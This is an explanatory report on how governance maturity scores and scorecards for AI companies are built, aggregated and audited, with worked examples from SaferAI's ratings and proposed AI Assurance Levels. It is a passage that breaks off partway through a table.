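# Governance maturity scores: how they are built and whether they track an organisation's safety

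## What a governance maturity score is and where it comes from

A governance maturity score is a rating of how developed and dependable an organisation's risk management is. Assessors use a stated scale, repeat the rating over time, and report it as a level, a grade or a percentage. Industrial employers have used similar ratings for workplace safety since the 1970s, and in the 1980s the US government asked for one to judge its software contractors. Researchers and non-profit groups now rate companies that build artificial intelligence in much the same way.

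Suppose an outside auditor rates an AI developer every year on a five-level scale, giving it a 2 the first year and a 3 the second. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels of such a scale. A company at level 2 may be aware of its risks but has few or no formal measures against them. A company at level 3 has a few measures in full operation, while most of the others are improvised or in early roll-out. The level depends on the percentage of relevant measures that the company fully operates, and level 3 begins at 37.5%. A developer that fully operates three of ten relevant safeguards one year and four the next would therefore move up to level 3.

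The rise from 2 to 3 means that the auditor found one more safeguard in operation, while six of the ten are still incomplete. It does not show that the developer is 50% safer than it was, or that its newest model is less dangerous than the one before. The score alone also doesn't show whether the new safeguard protects against anything serious, or whether the auditor watched it work or read about it in a policy document.

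People who rely on a governance maturity score usually want to know about something broader, which this report calls *systemic integrity*. The term has no standard definition. Here it means that an organisation's safeguards exist, operate as described, fit together and keep working under pressure. The New Zealand Office of the Auditor-General's *Monitoring organisational integrity* (2025) connects a related term, organisational integrity, with ethical decisions and actions. The two differ because an organisation full of honest people could still have safeguards that do not work.

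Any of the four parts can fail while the others work. A company may write down a procedure that nobody follows. Two safeguards may each work and still leave a gap, as when the security team and the testing team each assume the other checks models for internal use. A company may also follow a procedure only until a deadline approaches. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, observed that immature software organisations often cut back reviews and testing when a project falls behind schedule.

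### Model tests, certificates and assurance levels

A governance maturity score covers an organisation rather than a single AI model. It can include how the company protects its models from theft or who has the authority to halt a release, but it gives little information about how any particular model behaves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that testing one model for dangerous abilities is too narrow, because risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, and even a model that the company never releases can cause harm.

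A certificate also differs from a maturity score in that an organisation either passes or fails. Paulk (1995) compared the Capability Maturity Model with ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, and found that the standard sets minimal requirements while the model stresses continuous improvement, a contrast Paulk conceded was somewhat subjective. A company that barely meets the requirements gets the same certificate as one that far exceeds them, so some designers add maturity levels. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) does this for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Its assessor keeps the conformity result, then scores the evidence from 0 to 4 on matters such as monitoring and traceability. A set of rules converts those scores into one of five maturity levels.

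Assurance levels are the easiest to confuse with maturity levels, because both are often numbered scales. An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in a finding. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI developers, and undergoing an audit at the third level does not mean a company has reached maturity level 3.

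### Where maturity scores come from

The idea of maturity as a series of steps came out of manufacturing. Walter Shewhart was promoting statistical quality control by the 1930s, and in 1979 the quality specialist Philip Crosby published *Quality Is Free*, which included a grid of five stages that a business passes through, from "uncertainty" to "certainty". Ron Radice and others at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the grid to software. In 1986 Humphrey took the adapted grid to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, where the federal government wanted a method for assessing its software contractors. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) set out an early version, which the institute developed into the Capability Maturity Model.

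Paulk and colleagues define maturity as the extent to which a process is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". At the lowest of their five levels, Initial, success depends on individuals. A Repeatable organisation has enough project discipline to repeat earlier successes, and a Defined one has a documented standard process that all its projects adapt. At the Managed level the organisation measures its process and products, and at the Optimizing level it uses those measurements to keep improving. The levels form an ordinal scale, which means they are ranked but have no fixed distance between them. Paulk and colleagues expected the first step up to take up to several years and each later step about two.

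According to the Capability Maturity Model, organisations at its lowest level, Initial, frequently develop software that works, though late and over budget, through the competence and heroics of particular people. But such an organisation has no basis for predicting how its next project will go. This matters for safety because a company with a low score may have had no accidents, and that record may owe a great deal to a few careful employees who could leave.

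The same can happen to an improvement programme. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 20*, Humphrey recalled an early assessment of a US military laboratory at Gunter. The team found many things to fix, the laboratory adopted action plans, and its commander reported on them to the general who had asked for the assessment. The commander was then promoted and left. By Humphrey's account, six or seven successors did nothing with the plans over the next five or six years, until one ordered the staff to carry them out. A score that gave credit for the plans would have been misleading for years.

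Humphrey also insisted that the model "is not for the purpose of measuring an organization", and that refining it for ever greater precision was a mistake. He had wanted to motivate people to think about how they worked. But the project had started because a government needed a way to compare contractors when choosing between them. These uses conflict, because an organisation that wants to improve has good reason to show an assessor its weaknesses, while one that wants a contract has reason to hide them.

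Workplace safety ratings appeared at about the same time. Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, traces them to the International Safety Rating, which the International Loss Control Institute in the US state of Georgia developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It became the basis for five-star programmes that employers used in Australia, North America and South Africa. The South African programme, known as NOSA after the association that ran it, awarded stars based on both an audit score for management's effort and the site's rate of disabling injuries. The use of injury rates distinguished NOSA stars from software maturity levels, which depended on an organisation's practices.

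The third tradition concerns attitudes. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they treat information, especially unwelcome information. People in a pathological organisation hide unwelcome information, those in a bureaucratic one may ignore it, and those in a generative one look for it. Hudson's *Safety Culture*, a paper for a 1999 workshop, turned these types into a five-level scale for the oil and gas industry: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. A calculative organisation has procedures, risk assessments and statistics, and may have an impressive safety record, but Hudson held that it still treats safety as an add-on.

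Hudson assumed that accidents fall steadily as culture matures, and the evidence for this is uneven. Many case studies fit Westrum's types, but systematic tests are rarer, and some of those in medicine found no connection with outcomes. Hudson also expected mature organisations to spend less time on safety paperwork and to need no special safety meetings, because staff deal with safety in all their other meetings. An auditor who looks mainly for documents and minutes could therefore rate a calculative organisation above a generative one.

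### Maturity models and scorecards for AI companies

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) adapts the maturity model from software to AI governance. Its model is based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of recommended practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An evaluator rates statements about concrete actions, such as "we regularly evaluate and document" security issues, from 1 to 5 and gives the evidence for each rating.

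Technology companies had already published their own maturity models, but Dotan and colleagues objected that a company that defines good AI governance has a stake in the definition, and that the existing models offered only one path to maturity. In Salesforce's model, for example, written policy comes before practice. A start-up told the researchers that it was already carrying out AI ethics processes, and worried that assessors would overlook them because it lacked company-wide written policies. Dotan and colleagues therefore let a company start with either policy or practice. The drawback is that their averages do not work like Humphrey's levels, where each step builds on the one below, and two companies with the same average may have quite different practices in place.

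Dotan and colleagues rate only process in their model. They leave out whether a company's measures reduce harm, partly because the NIST framework does the same and partly because concepts such as fairness depend so much on context. They accept that an organisation could therefore find ways to look mature and still do poorly on the harms themselves.

How reliable any of these scores is depends on who collected the evidence and what they could see. In an audit, someone who is not responsible for an organisation's practices checks them against stated criteria, with access to non-public evidence. A scorecard is a rating that outsiders publish, based mostly on public documents and surveys. The ratings by the non-profit SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index are scorecards. Reuel and colleagues also used weaker evidence than an audit would, because they scored 1,000 organisations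 from senior executives' answers to a questionnaire.

If a company has no public record of safety incidents, an auditor can ask to see its internal log. Someone compiling a scorecard cannot tell whether the company keeps no log or keeps one without publishing it, so a low mark may reflect secrecy more than neglect. Dotan and colleagues ask evaluators to record a lack of evidence separately from evidence that a practice is absent, but evaluators who have only public documents can often record only the lack of evidence. A score can also be too high. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld unwelcome results. Published scores of AI companies so far rest largely on public documents and company surveys, so they are scorecard results. Yearly audit-based ratings of developers are still mostly hypothetical.

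### Reliability, validity and indicators

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring of the same organisation gives the same result. If two audit teams visit a developer in the same month and one gives it a 2 and the other a 4, the score is unreliable. Dotan and colleagues expect wide variation between evaluators under their current guidelines and see some subjectivity as a virtue, because they care more about the reasons for a score than the number. This approach makes sense for a company trying to improve, but it is poorly suited to ranking companies.

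Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure, in this case safety. If chemical plants that score 4 have as many explosions as similar plants that score 1, the score has little validity as a measure of explosion risk. Reliability does not guarantee validity. Two auditors who rate a plant by counting the pages of its safety manual will agree on the rating but learn almost nothing about the plant's safety.

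To check validity, researchers need an outcome measure, which is a count or rate of actual harm or failure, such as the number of workers killed each year. Outcome measures are lagging indicators because they record harm after it has happened. A leading indicator measures something that should affect future harm, such as the share of fire alarms that staff tested on schedule. The injury rate in a NOSA star is a lagging indicator, and the effort score is a leading one.

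A maturity score that rates only practices is entirely a leading indicator, so a company can act on it before anyone gets hurt. Lagging indicators are slow, and where the harm is severe but rare, several years without an incident are weak evidence that the danger is low. The most mature organisations on Hudson's ladder are not reassured by a run without accidents, an attitude known as "chronic unease". But a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm, and someone eventually has to check it against the harm that occurs.

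### From score to practice, and from practice to safety

A governance maturity score supports a conclusion about safety only if two things are true. Organisations with higher scores must actually do more to manage their risks, or do it more dependably, and those practices must reduce harm.

The first link may not hold automatically. Dotan and colleagues cite 2022 figures in which 76% of large companies reported making AI ethics commitments, employing AI ethics staff or engaging in public thought leadership, while 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% reported keeping an incident log. An assessor who gives credit for commitments will therefore rate the industry as much more mature than an assessor who checks for incident logs will.

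*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), a stress test of the NIST framework, uses scoring rules that guard against both failures. The scorer must not reward polish, length or governance documents by themselves. Activity counts as governance value only if it improves something such as escalation or the quality of decisions. It counts as risk reduction only if a further mechanism makes harm less likely or less severe.

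The fourth safeguard at the developer that went from 2 to 3 might be a risk officer who must approve every release. If the officer approves releases without reviewing them, the score has risen without any improvement in practice. If the officer reads every test report carefully but the tests cannot detect the ability that makes the model dangerous, practice has improved but the public is no safer. An auditor with access to the release records could discover the first problem. Even a very thorough audit of the officer's work could miss the second, so researchers would have to look for it in what happened after the releases.

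## How criteria are rated and combined into one number

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the non-profit SaferAI, is one of the most detailed scorecards of AI companies. It uses 65 criteria to rate 12 frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies explain how they will identify and manage severe risks from their models. One criterion is "The company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources." For full marks, a company must describe a senior manager who advises on risk, oversees how the company manages it and has enough staff. This manager must not also own the risks, because they could then end up checking their own decisions.

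Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or deploy models and oversees the safety policy. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75%, noting that it was unclear whether the officer makes the risk decisions or challenges other people's. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each got 25% for roles that partly matched the criterion, and the other eight companies got 0%.

Anthropic's 75% on the risk officer criterion is then averaged three times. The criterion is one of six in a group on advice and challenge. Anthropic scored 10%, 50%, 25%, 75% and 0% on the other five, so its group score is 39%. The group is a fifth of the mark for risk governance, where Anthropic scored 49%, and risk governance is a quarter of the overall score, which was 34%. The risk officer criterion therefore accounts for 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4 of the total, or about 0.8%. If Anthropic abolished the post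 and nothing else changed, its overall score would fall by about 0.6 of a percentage point.

### From ratings to a level

Other assessors use thresholds instead of averages. The best-known procedure is in ISO/IEC 33020 (ISO/IEC, 2019), a standard for assessing processes in any industry. The assessor rates one process at a time, such as how a company handles incidents, on up to nine *process attributes*, which are general properties that any process can have.

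A process that fails to achieve its purpose is at level 0. Level 1 has one attribute, whether the process achieves its purpose. Level 2 has two attributes, whether someone manages the performance of the process and whether someone controls its documents. Level 3 covers whether the organisation has defined a standard version of the process and whether people use it. Level 4 concerns measurement and level 5 concerns innovation, with two attributes each.

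Each attribute has a list of outcomes to look for. Managing performance has seven, including that responsibilities are assigned and that the people doing the work are competent. The assessor then judges how far the process achieves the attribute as a whole. The percentage bands below appear in VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE PAM v4.0* (2023), the car industry's adaptation of the standard, and VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE PAM 4.1 Preview* (2026) keeps them.

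| Rating | Achievement | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Not achieved | 0 to 15% | Little or no evidence |
| Partially achieved | over 15 to 50% | Some achievement, parts of it unpredictable |
| Largely achieved | over 50 to 85% | A systematic approach with some weaknesses |
| Fully achieved | over 85 to 100% | A complete approach with no significant weaknesses |

According to MathWorks' *Automotive SPICE*, a process reaches a level only if every attribute of that level is largely or fully achieved and every attribute of the lower levels is fully achieved.

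Suppose an assessor rates a developer's incident handling process at 86% for achieving its purpose, 90% on both level 2 attributes and 60% on both level 3 attributes. The first three ratings count as fully achieved and the last two as largely achieved, so the process is at level 3. If the first rating were 85%, that attribute would be only largely achieved, which is enough for level 1 but not for level 2. This one-point difference would lower the process from level 3 to level 1, but it would lower the average of the five ratings only from 77.2% to 77.0%.

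Assessors judge the ratings by reading work products and interviewing the people who perform and manage the process, so they cannot tell 85% from 86%. But the strict rule has a purpose, since it stops a company from using good documentation to make up for a process that does not work.

When an assessor looks at the same process in several projects, the standard allows three rating methods. The assessor can rate every outcome in every project and then combine the results, rate every attribute in every project and combine those, or make one judgement across all the projects. The lead assessor picks the method and must report it. The first two methods record how each project did, so a reader can find the one where incident handling failed. With the third, the overall judgement may hide that failure.

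According to ISO/IEC, even a sound level shows only that an organisation can perform a process at that level and does not guarantee that it will.

### Staged and continuous scales

Automotive SPICE covers 32 processes, so a full assessment could produce 32 separate levels. Specialists call this a *continuous* scale. Each process moves up at its own pace, and the result is a profile of levels. On a *staged* scale, the whole organisation gets one level and must meet all the requirements of that level and the ones below it. The original Capability Maturity Model was staged. A software company with excellent testing but no project planning would have been placed at the model's lowest level, while a continuous scale would show both the strength and the weakness.

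A single level is easier for a buyer or regulator to use, but a staged scale assumes one right order for acquiring practices. Dotan and colleagues disliked this assumption in technology companies' own models. Microsoft's model, for example, puts support from senior management at the last stage, although in small firms the founder often starts the effort.

Researchers can test an assumed order. In the 1940s the social scientist Louis Guttman proposed that a set of items forms a scale if anyone who has a harder item also has all the easier ones. An organisation with three practices out of five would then have the three easiest, and the number alone would tell a reader which ones. The analyst counts the exceptions and calculates a coefficient of reproducibility:

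reproducibility = 1 − (exceptions ÷ all ratings)

With 20 organisations, five practices and eight exceptions, the coefficient is 1 − 8/100, or 0.92. By convention, 0.90 or higher counts as a scale, but the coefficient can also be high because nearly every organisation has, or lacks, the same practices.

Guttman's test leaves no room for chance. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch later gave each organisation a maturity *m* and each practice a difficulty *d*, and made the probability that the organisation has the practice depend on the difference:

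probability = e^(m − d) ÷ (1 + e^(m − d))

When maturity equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% when maturity is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. The analyst estimates maturity and difficulty from the data, then looks for practices that do not fit, such as one that is more common among immature organisations than mature ones. If the data fit, *m* has equal units, unlike the raw levels of a maturity model.

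SaferAI's scores on five governance practices don't fit any single order of difficulty, if a company counts as having a practice when it scored at least 50%. Only Anthropic has an executive risk officer, only OpenAI has a committee that advises management on risk, only G42 has a risk committee of managers, and only Microsoft involves internal auditors. OpenAI and Naver both have a board committee that oversees risk. A staged model that required the advisory committee at level 2 and the risk officer at level 3 would hold Anthropic at level 1, and one that reversed the two would hold OpenAI there instead. Twelve policy documents are too few to settle how these practices develop in real companies, but they don't support a fixed order.

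Even a perfect fit would show only the order in which organisations tend to adopt practices, not that skipping one is dangerous.

The software tester James Bach made a related attack on the Capability Maturity Model in *The Immaturity of the CMM* (1994). Bach argued that the model was based on the experience of knowledgeable people rather than a formal theory, so a rival model from other knowledgeable people would be just as credible. Bach considered the empirical support vague and thought it could fit other models too. Bach also complained that the model overvalued process and neglected people, that successful makers of commercial software would have been rated at level 1, and that companies would start pursuing higher levels instead of improving their work.

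The model's defenders could answer some of these criticisms. Paulk and colleagues had already written that the model did not cover hiring, motivating or keeping good staff, and the Software Engineering Institute later published a separate maturity model for managing people. They had also accepted that a level 1 organisation could produce good software, and that an organisation could usefully borrow a practice from a higher level. But they opposed skipping a whole level, because they expected advanced practices to fail without the basic ones. The institute also collected reports from companies whose productivity and quality had improved as they adopted the model. These reports may show that the practices are useful, but they do not test whether the five levels are in the right order, so they leave that part of Bach's criticism unanswered.

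### Averaging steps that may not be equal

Many assessors convert levels into points and average them, which also means assuming how far apart the levels are. Reuel and colleagues gave organisational practices 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points for the five levels, averaged the points, and converted the average back into one of five levels. Suppose company X is at level 1 for identifying risks and level 5 for procurement, while company Y is at level 3 for both. Both companies average 50 points and are rated level 3.

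An assessor who thinks the early steps matter most might instead assign 0, 40, 70, 90 and 100 points, and Company Y would then lead by 70 to 50. With 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100 points, X would lead by 50 to 30. All three sets of points keep the levels in the same order, and the levels themselves give no reason to prefer one set.

In Dotan and colleagues' model, an evaluator rates each activity low, medium or high on three criteria: how much of the recommended ground it covers, how robust it is (for example, whether it is regular and properly resourced), and how diverse a group of people gives input. Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1, 4 or 5 points give a 2, 6 or 7 give a 3, 8 give a 4 and 9 give a 5. An activity that is low on all three criteria goes from 1 to 2 if it improves to medium on one of them, but stays at 2 if it then improves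 to medium on a second. An activity that is high on coverage and robustness but low on diversity of input scores 3, the same as one that is medium on all three.

### SaferAI's ratings of 12 companies

Stelling and colleagues use a scale with uneven steps: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. They wanted finer distinctions near the ends, such as between a company that leaves a subject out and one that barely mentions it. A score of 25% means limited information and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. They reserve 100% for exemplary treatment. A firm promise such as "we will" scores higher than a discretionary one such as "we may consider".

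The criteria come from a risk management framework that adapts practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be. For a few criteria they use the higher of two scores, so a company can earn full credit for its security measures through strong outside verification even if its own description of them gives little detail.

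One researcher drafted the scores for the first three dimensions and a second drafted those for governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores, checking the reasons for them and their consistency between companies, and the group revised them until few disagreements remained. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. The process was careful, but it did not measure reliability, which would require separate teams to score the same documents without seeing each other's scores.

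The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33% and G42 third with 24%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Eight of the 12 companies scored 20% or less, and none exceeded 50% in any of the four dimensions.

These figures compare the companies with an ideal that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. To find out what was achievable, they took the highest score any company had earned on each criterion and combined those scores with the usual weights. A hypothetical company with those top scores would reach 54%, three times the median.

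| Dimension | Median | Best of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, possibly because AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had. The 39% for risk analysis may mean that nobody has yet developed good methods for it. For example, no company stated the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity.

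One company may not be able to carry out all the policies behind the 54% together. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The companies outside that group may have better ideas, or they may find ambitious promises easier to make because fewer people are pressing them to follow through.

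Stelling and colleagues say they rate whether a company has made commitments, not how good those commitments are. A company can earn a good mark for defining the level of capability at which it will add safeguards, even if that level is too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It can also earn a good mark for hiring outside auditors, even if they lack expertise or independence. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company with strong practices and a short policy could score below one with a long policy that it ignores. Anthropic's 34% is a score for its framework and does not mean that the company has a third of the safeguards it needs.

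### Four formulas and two companies

Suppose two AI developers are rated on four equally weighted criteria: model testing, security, incident reporting and the authority to halt a release. Company A scores 80 on the first three but 20 on the last, because hardly anyone there can stop a launch. Company B scores 60 on all four.

In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the ratings and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, which add up to 1. The gate in the last row caps the total at 40 if the critical criterion, here the authority to halt a release, scores below 50.

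| Rule | Formula | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ | 65 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ | about 57 | 60 |
| Minimum | the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | 20 | 60 |
| Gate | the weighted mean, or the cap if that is lower and the critical criterion fails | 40 | 60 |

With the same ratings, Company A scores higher than Company B under the weighted mean and lower under the other three rules. The ranking also depends on the weights. B would lead even under the weighted mean if the authority to halt a release carried more than a third of the weight, and A would lead under the geometric mean too if that criterion carried less than about a fifth.

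The right formula depends on how the safeguards work together. For example, one safeguard might stop 80% of the accidents that reach it and another 20%. If they stand one behind the other and fail independently, they stop 84% between them, the same as two 60% safeguards. If they guard two separate routes with equal traffic, they stop 50%. If an attacker can choose the route, they stop 20%. The same reasoning applies to maturity ratings, although these are not success rates. A weighted mean suits practices that can stand in for each other, and a minimum suits cases where any one weakness is enough to cause disaster. A gap between two safeguards that each work well doesn't lower the score under any of the four formulas, so a high score leaves part of systemic integrity unexamined.

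SaferAI's published results contain a real version of the A and B example. Across the four dimensions, Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49%, and OpenAI scored 32, 28, 38 and 35%. Anthropic leads by about one point on the mean, but OpenAI leads by 33.0 to 32.4 on the geometric mean and by 28 to 21 on the minimum. The two are so close that their ranking depends more on the formula than on the companies.

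The stricter rules, the minimum and the geometric mean, would give every company a score of 0 if applied to the individual criteria, because all 12 companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. The geometric mean multiplies the ratings together, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Designers can avoid this by setting a lowest possible rating of, say, 1%, but then the choice of that floor affects the result.

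Unless a rating is zero, a geometric mean of many criteria gives less protection against a low rating on one of them than people might expect. The risk officer criterion has 0.8% of the weight in SaferAI's scheme. If a company's rating on it fell from 75% to 10%, the geometric mean of all the criteria would fall by less than 2%. An assessor who thinks a company without an independent risk officer should never get a good score needs a gate on that criterion.

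*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses gates, or minimum requirements, in a maturity model for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. It rates individual software releases rather than organisations, but the arithmetic is the same. Assessors rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether a run can continue without limit, and the weighted score earns one "stripe" for every 12.5 points, up to seven. A release can earn more than two stripes only if the developer's safety measures have worked in actual runs, not just been described.

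Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agents using only their code and documentation, so none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen received one stripe, one received two, and the other 12 were left undecided because the language models acting as judges had not seen the necessary files. The thresholds decided the levels, so changing a capability's scoring weight from 3% to 5% would have made no difference. The choice of evidence mattered more. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but when they saw a different selection, only 11 of 22 did.

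Naik and colleagues cite a checklist that uses the minimum, the 2017 ML Test Score, which has 28 tests for machine-learning systems. A team's result is its lowest score across four sections, so it cannot neglect one section and make up the points elsewhere. The drawback is that a team can greatly improve the other three sections without changing its result.

### Why raters rank the same companies differently

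SaferAI's study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which gives letter grades, also put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group assessed. They read only the frameworks, where Meta made more explicit commitments to model how its risks could lead to harm and to monitor its models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary phrases, such as saying that its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also covered safety research and the reports that companies publish about their models. The AI Safety Index, for instance, had 33 indicators in six domains.

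The rankings do not strictly contradict each other, because Meta could have the firmer policy and Google DeepMind the better overall record. But a reader told only that one company "scores higher on safety" would draw opposite conclusions from the rankings, and SaferAI's one-point difference is too small to show which company is safer.

Investors had already seen agencies disagree on ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and found that the correlations between their ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at above 0.9.

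To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and split the disagreement into three parts. *Scope* covers cases where one agency includes something another leaves out, such as lobbying. *Measurement* covers cases where both rate the same thing with different indicators. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover, for example, and another by the number of related court cases. *Weights* covers differences in how much importance the agencies give each category.

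Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38%, and weights (how much each category counts) for only 6%. Raters who argue mainly about weights may therefore be focusing on the smallest source of disagreement. The choice of formula still matters, because a gate or a minimum can reverse a ranking in ways that a change of weights would not.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a *rater effect*, in which a company that did well with an agency in one category tended to do well with the same agency in others. An analyst's general opinion of a company may be influencing its marks in each category. The same could happen in a scorecard of AI companies where one person gives the first scores for most criteria, and reviewers who already know those scores might not notice the effect.

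The ESG percentages may not apply to AI companies. For Meta and Google DeepMind, scope seems to explain more of the disagreement than measurement does, because SaferAI left out whole categories of evidence that the other two scorecards included. Checking this properly would require sorting the criteria of all three scorecards into common categories, as Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon did. This would be fairly easy for SaferAI's scorecard, because Stelling and colleagues publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores. A reader who thinks they scored Google DeepMind's "may be updated" too low can change that rating and recalculate the total.

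## What auditors can see, and how far their findings can be trusted

Outsiders can recalculate SaferAI's scores from public documents. They can't see the release records and staff interviews behind an audit, so they have to judge the audit's result by how the auditor gathered that evidence.

Suppose a company requires a safety review before each model release. An auditor needs to find out whether the review exists, is well designed and operates. A written policy and a named person in charge are enough to show that it exists. To judge the design, the auditor asks whether reviewers get the test results in time, know enough to understand them, and have the power to stop a release. Only past releases can show that the review operates. For each one, the auditor looks for a review dated before the launch, a record of the reviewers' questions, and signs that somebody answered them. If reviewers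 have never delayed a release, every model may have been ready, or the reviewers may approve whatever they get.

### Auditing the release review

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope, including what counts as a release. The company might review public launches but not models that only its own engineers use or versions adapted for one customer. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. They want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find a problem, and they want audit reports to list any exclusions and the reasons for them.

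They must also agree on what the auditor is judging. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates compliance, or whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy, or whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. A company whose release review is quick and undemanding could pass on compliance and fail on adequacy. The paper also describes different ways to assess compliance. The auditor can break the framework into controls and check whether each one is in place, or break it into processes and rate the maturity of each. Only the second method produces a maturity score.

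The auditor would next ask for documents. For the release review, these would be the policy, the completed review forms, the minutes of meetings where reviewers discussed a launch, and the technical logs that record when each model went live. The logs are especially useful because they were not written to impress an auditor. If a model went live on Tuesday and its review form is dated that Thursday, the review did not come before the release, even if the policy required it to.

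Interviews help explain the records. The auditor should talk to the engineers who wait for approval as well as to the reviewers, and should ask what happened at the last launch instead of whether people follow the policy. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management, but warn that some may censor themselves.

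The auditor then samples past decisions and checks their records. Next, the auditor runs live tests, which might include sitting in on a current review or submitting a release request with a test result missing to see whether anyone notices. Auditors with enough access can also rerun some of the company's own model tests and check that customers are using the model the reviewers approved.

Suppose an auditor drafts a finding that three of 25 sampled models went live before their reviews were complete. Given a chance to correct errors, the company shows that one of the three was a relaunch of a model that had already passed. Brundage and colleagues would include such responses in the audit record, so that readers can see what the company disputed and how the auditor dealt with it. They also expect companies to fix some problems before publication, so the report needs to state whether the rating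 describes the company before or after those fixes.

The final step, the rating, can still go wrong. In two of 25 releases, a model reached the public without a finished review, which leaves 92% compliance. An assessor who simply applied the ISO/IEC 33020 scale to that figure would rate the review "fully achieved". If the company had refused without good reason to hand over the release logs, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion.

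### What a sample of 25 decisions can show

If a company skips the review for a share *p* of its decisions, and the auditor picks *n* decisions at random from a large number, the chance of finding no skipped review is:

chance of finding none = (1 − p)^n

If a company skips 5% of its reviews, an auditor who checks 25 decisions at random has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of finding no skipped reviews. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would need to check 59 decisions, or 299 if the company skipped only 1% of its reviews.

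A sample of 25 with no skipped reviews rules out only skip rates above about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This is enough to say that the company does not routinely ignore the review, but not that it always carries it out.

Major model releases are often few enough that an auditor can check every one. If a company made 40 releases in a year and skipped the review for two, a random sample of 25 would miss both about 13% of the time. Sampling makes more sense for frequent decisions, such as approving small changes to a safety filter.

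This arithmetic doesn't apply if the company picks the sample. A company with 500 decisions, 25 of them unreviewed, has 475 reviewed ones to offer, so the auditor could check 25, or even 250, and find nothing wrong. This can happen without dishonesty, because an employee asked for "some examples" will naturally choose the ones with complete files.

An auditor can make a similar mistake with a random sample by drawing it from the list of completed reviews, which leaves out any release that skipped review. The auditor should start from the deployment logs and look for the review of each release. A company could still hide a model by keeping it out of the logs, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also track how a company uses its computing power. Large amounts of unexplained use may point to an undisclosed model.

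Skipped reviews are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If people skip them under pressure, the gaps will cluster around rushed launches. A sensible auditor would check every release that went out close to a deadline or a competitor's announcement, and a random sample of the rest.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's time and access determine how much of this they can do. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels that describe the possibilities.

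| Level | Time and access | Reliance on the company | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside testing of one system, a few internal documents and interviews | Takes the company's statements largely at face value | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, decision records, interviews across departments | Relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that samples are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
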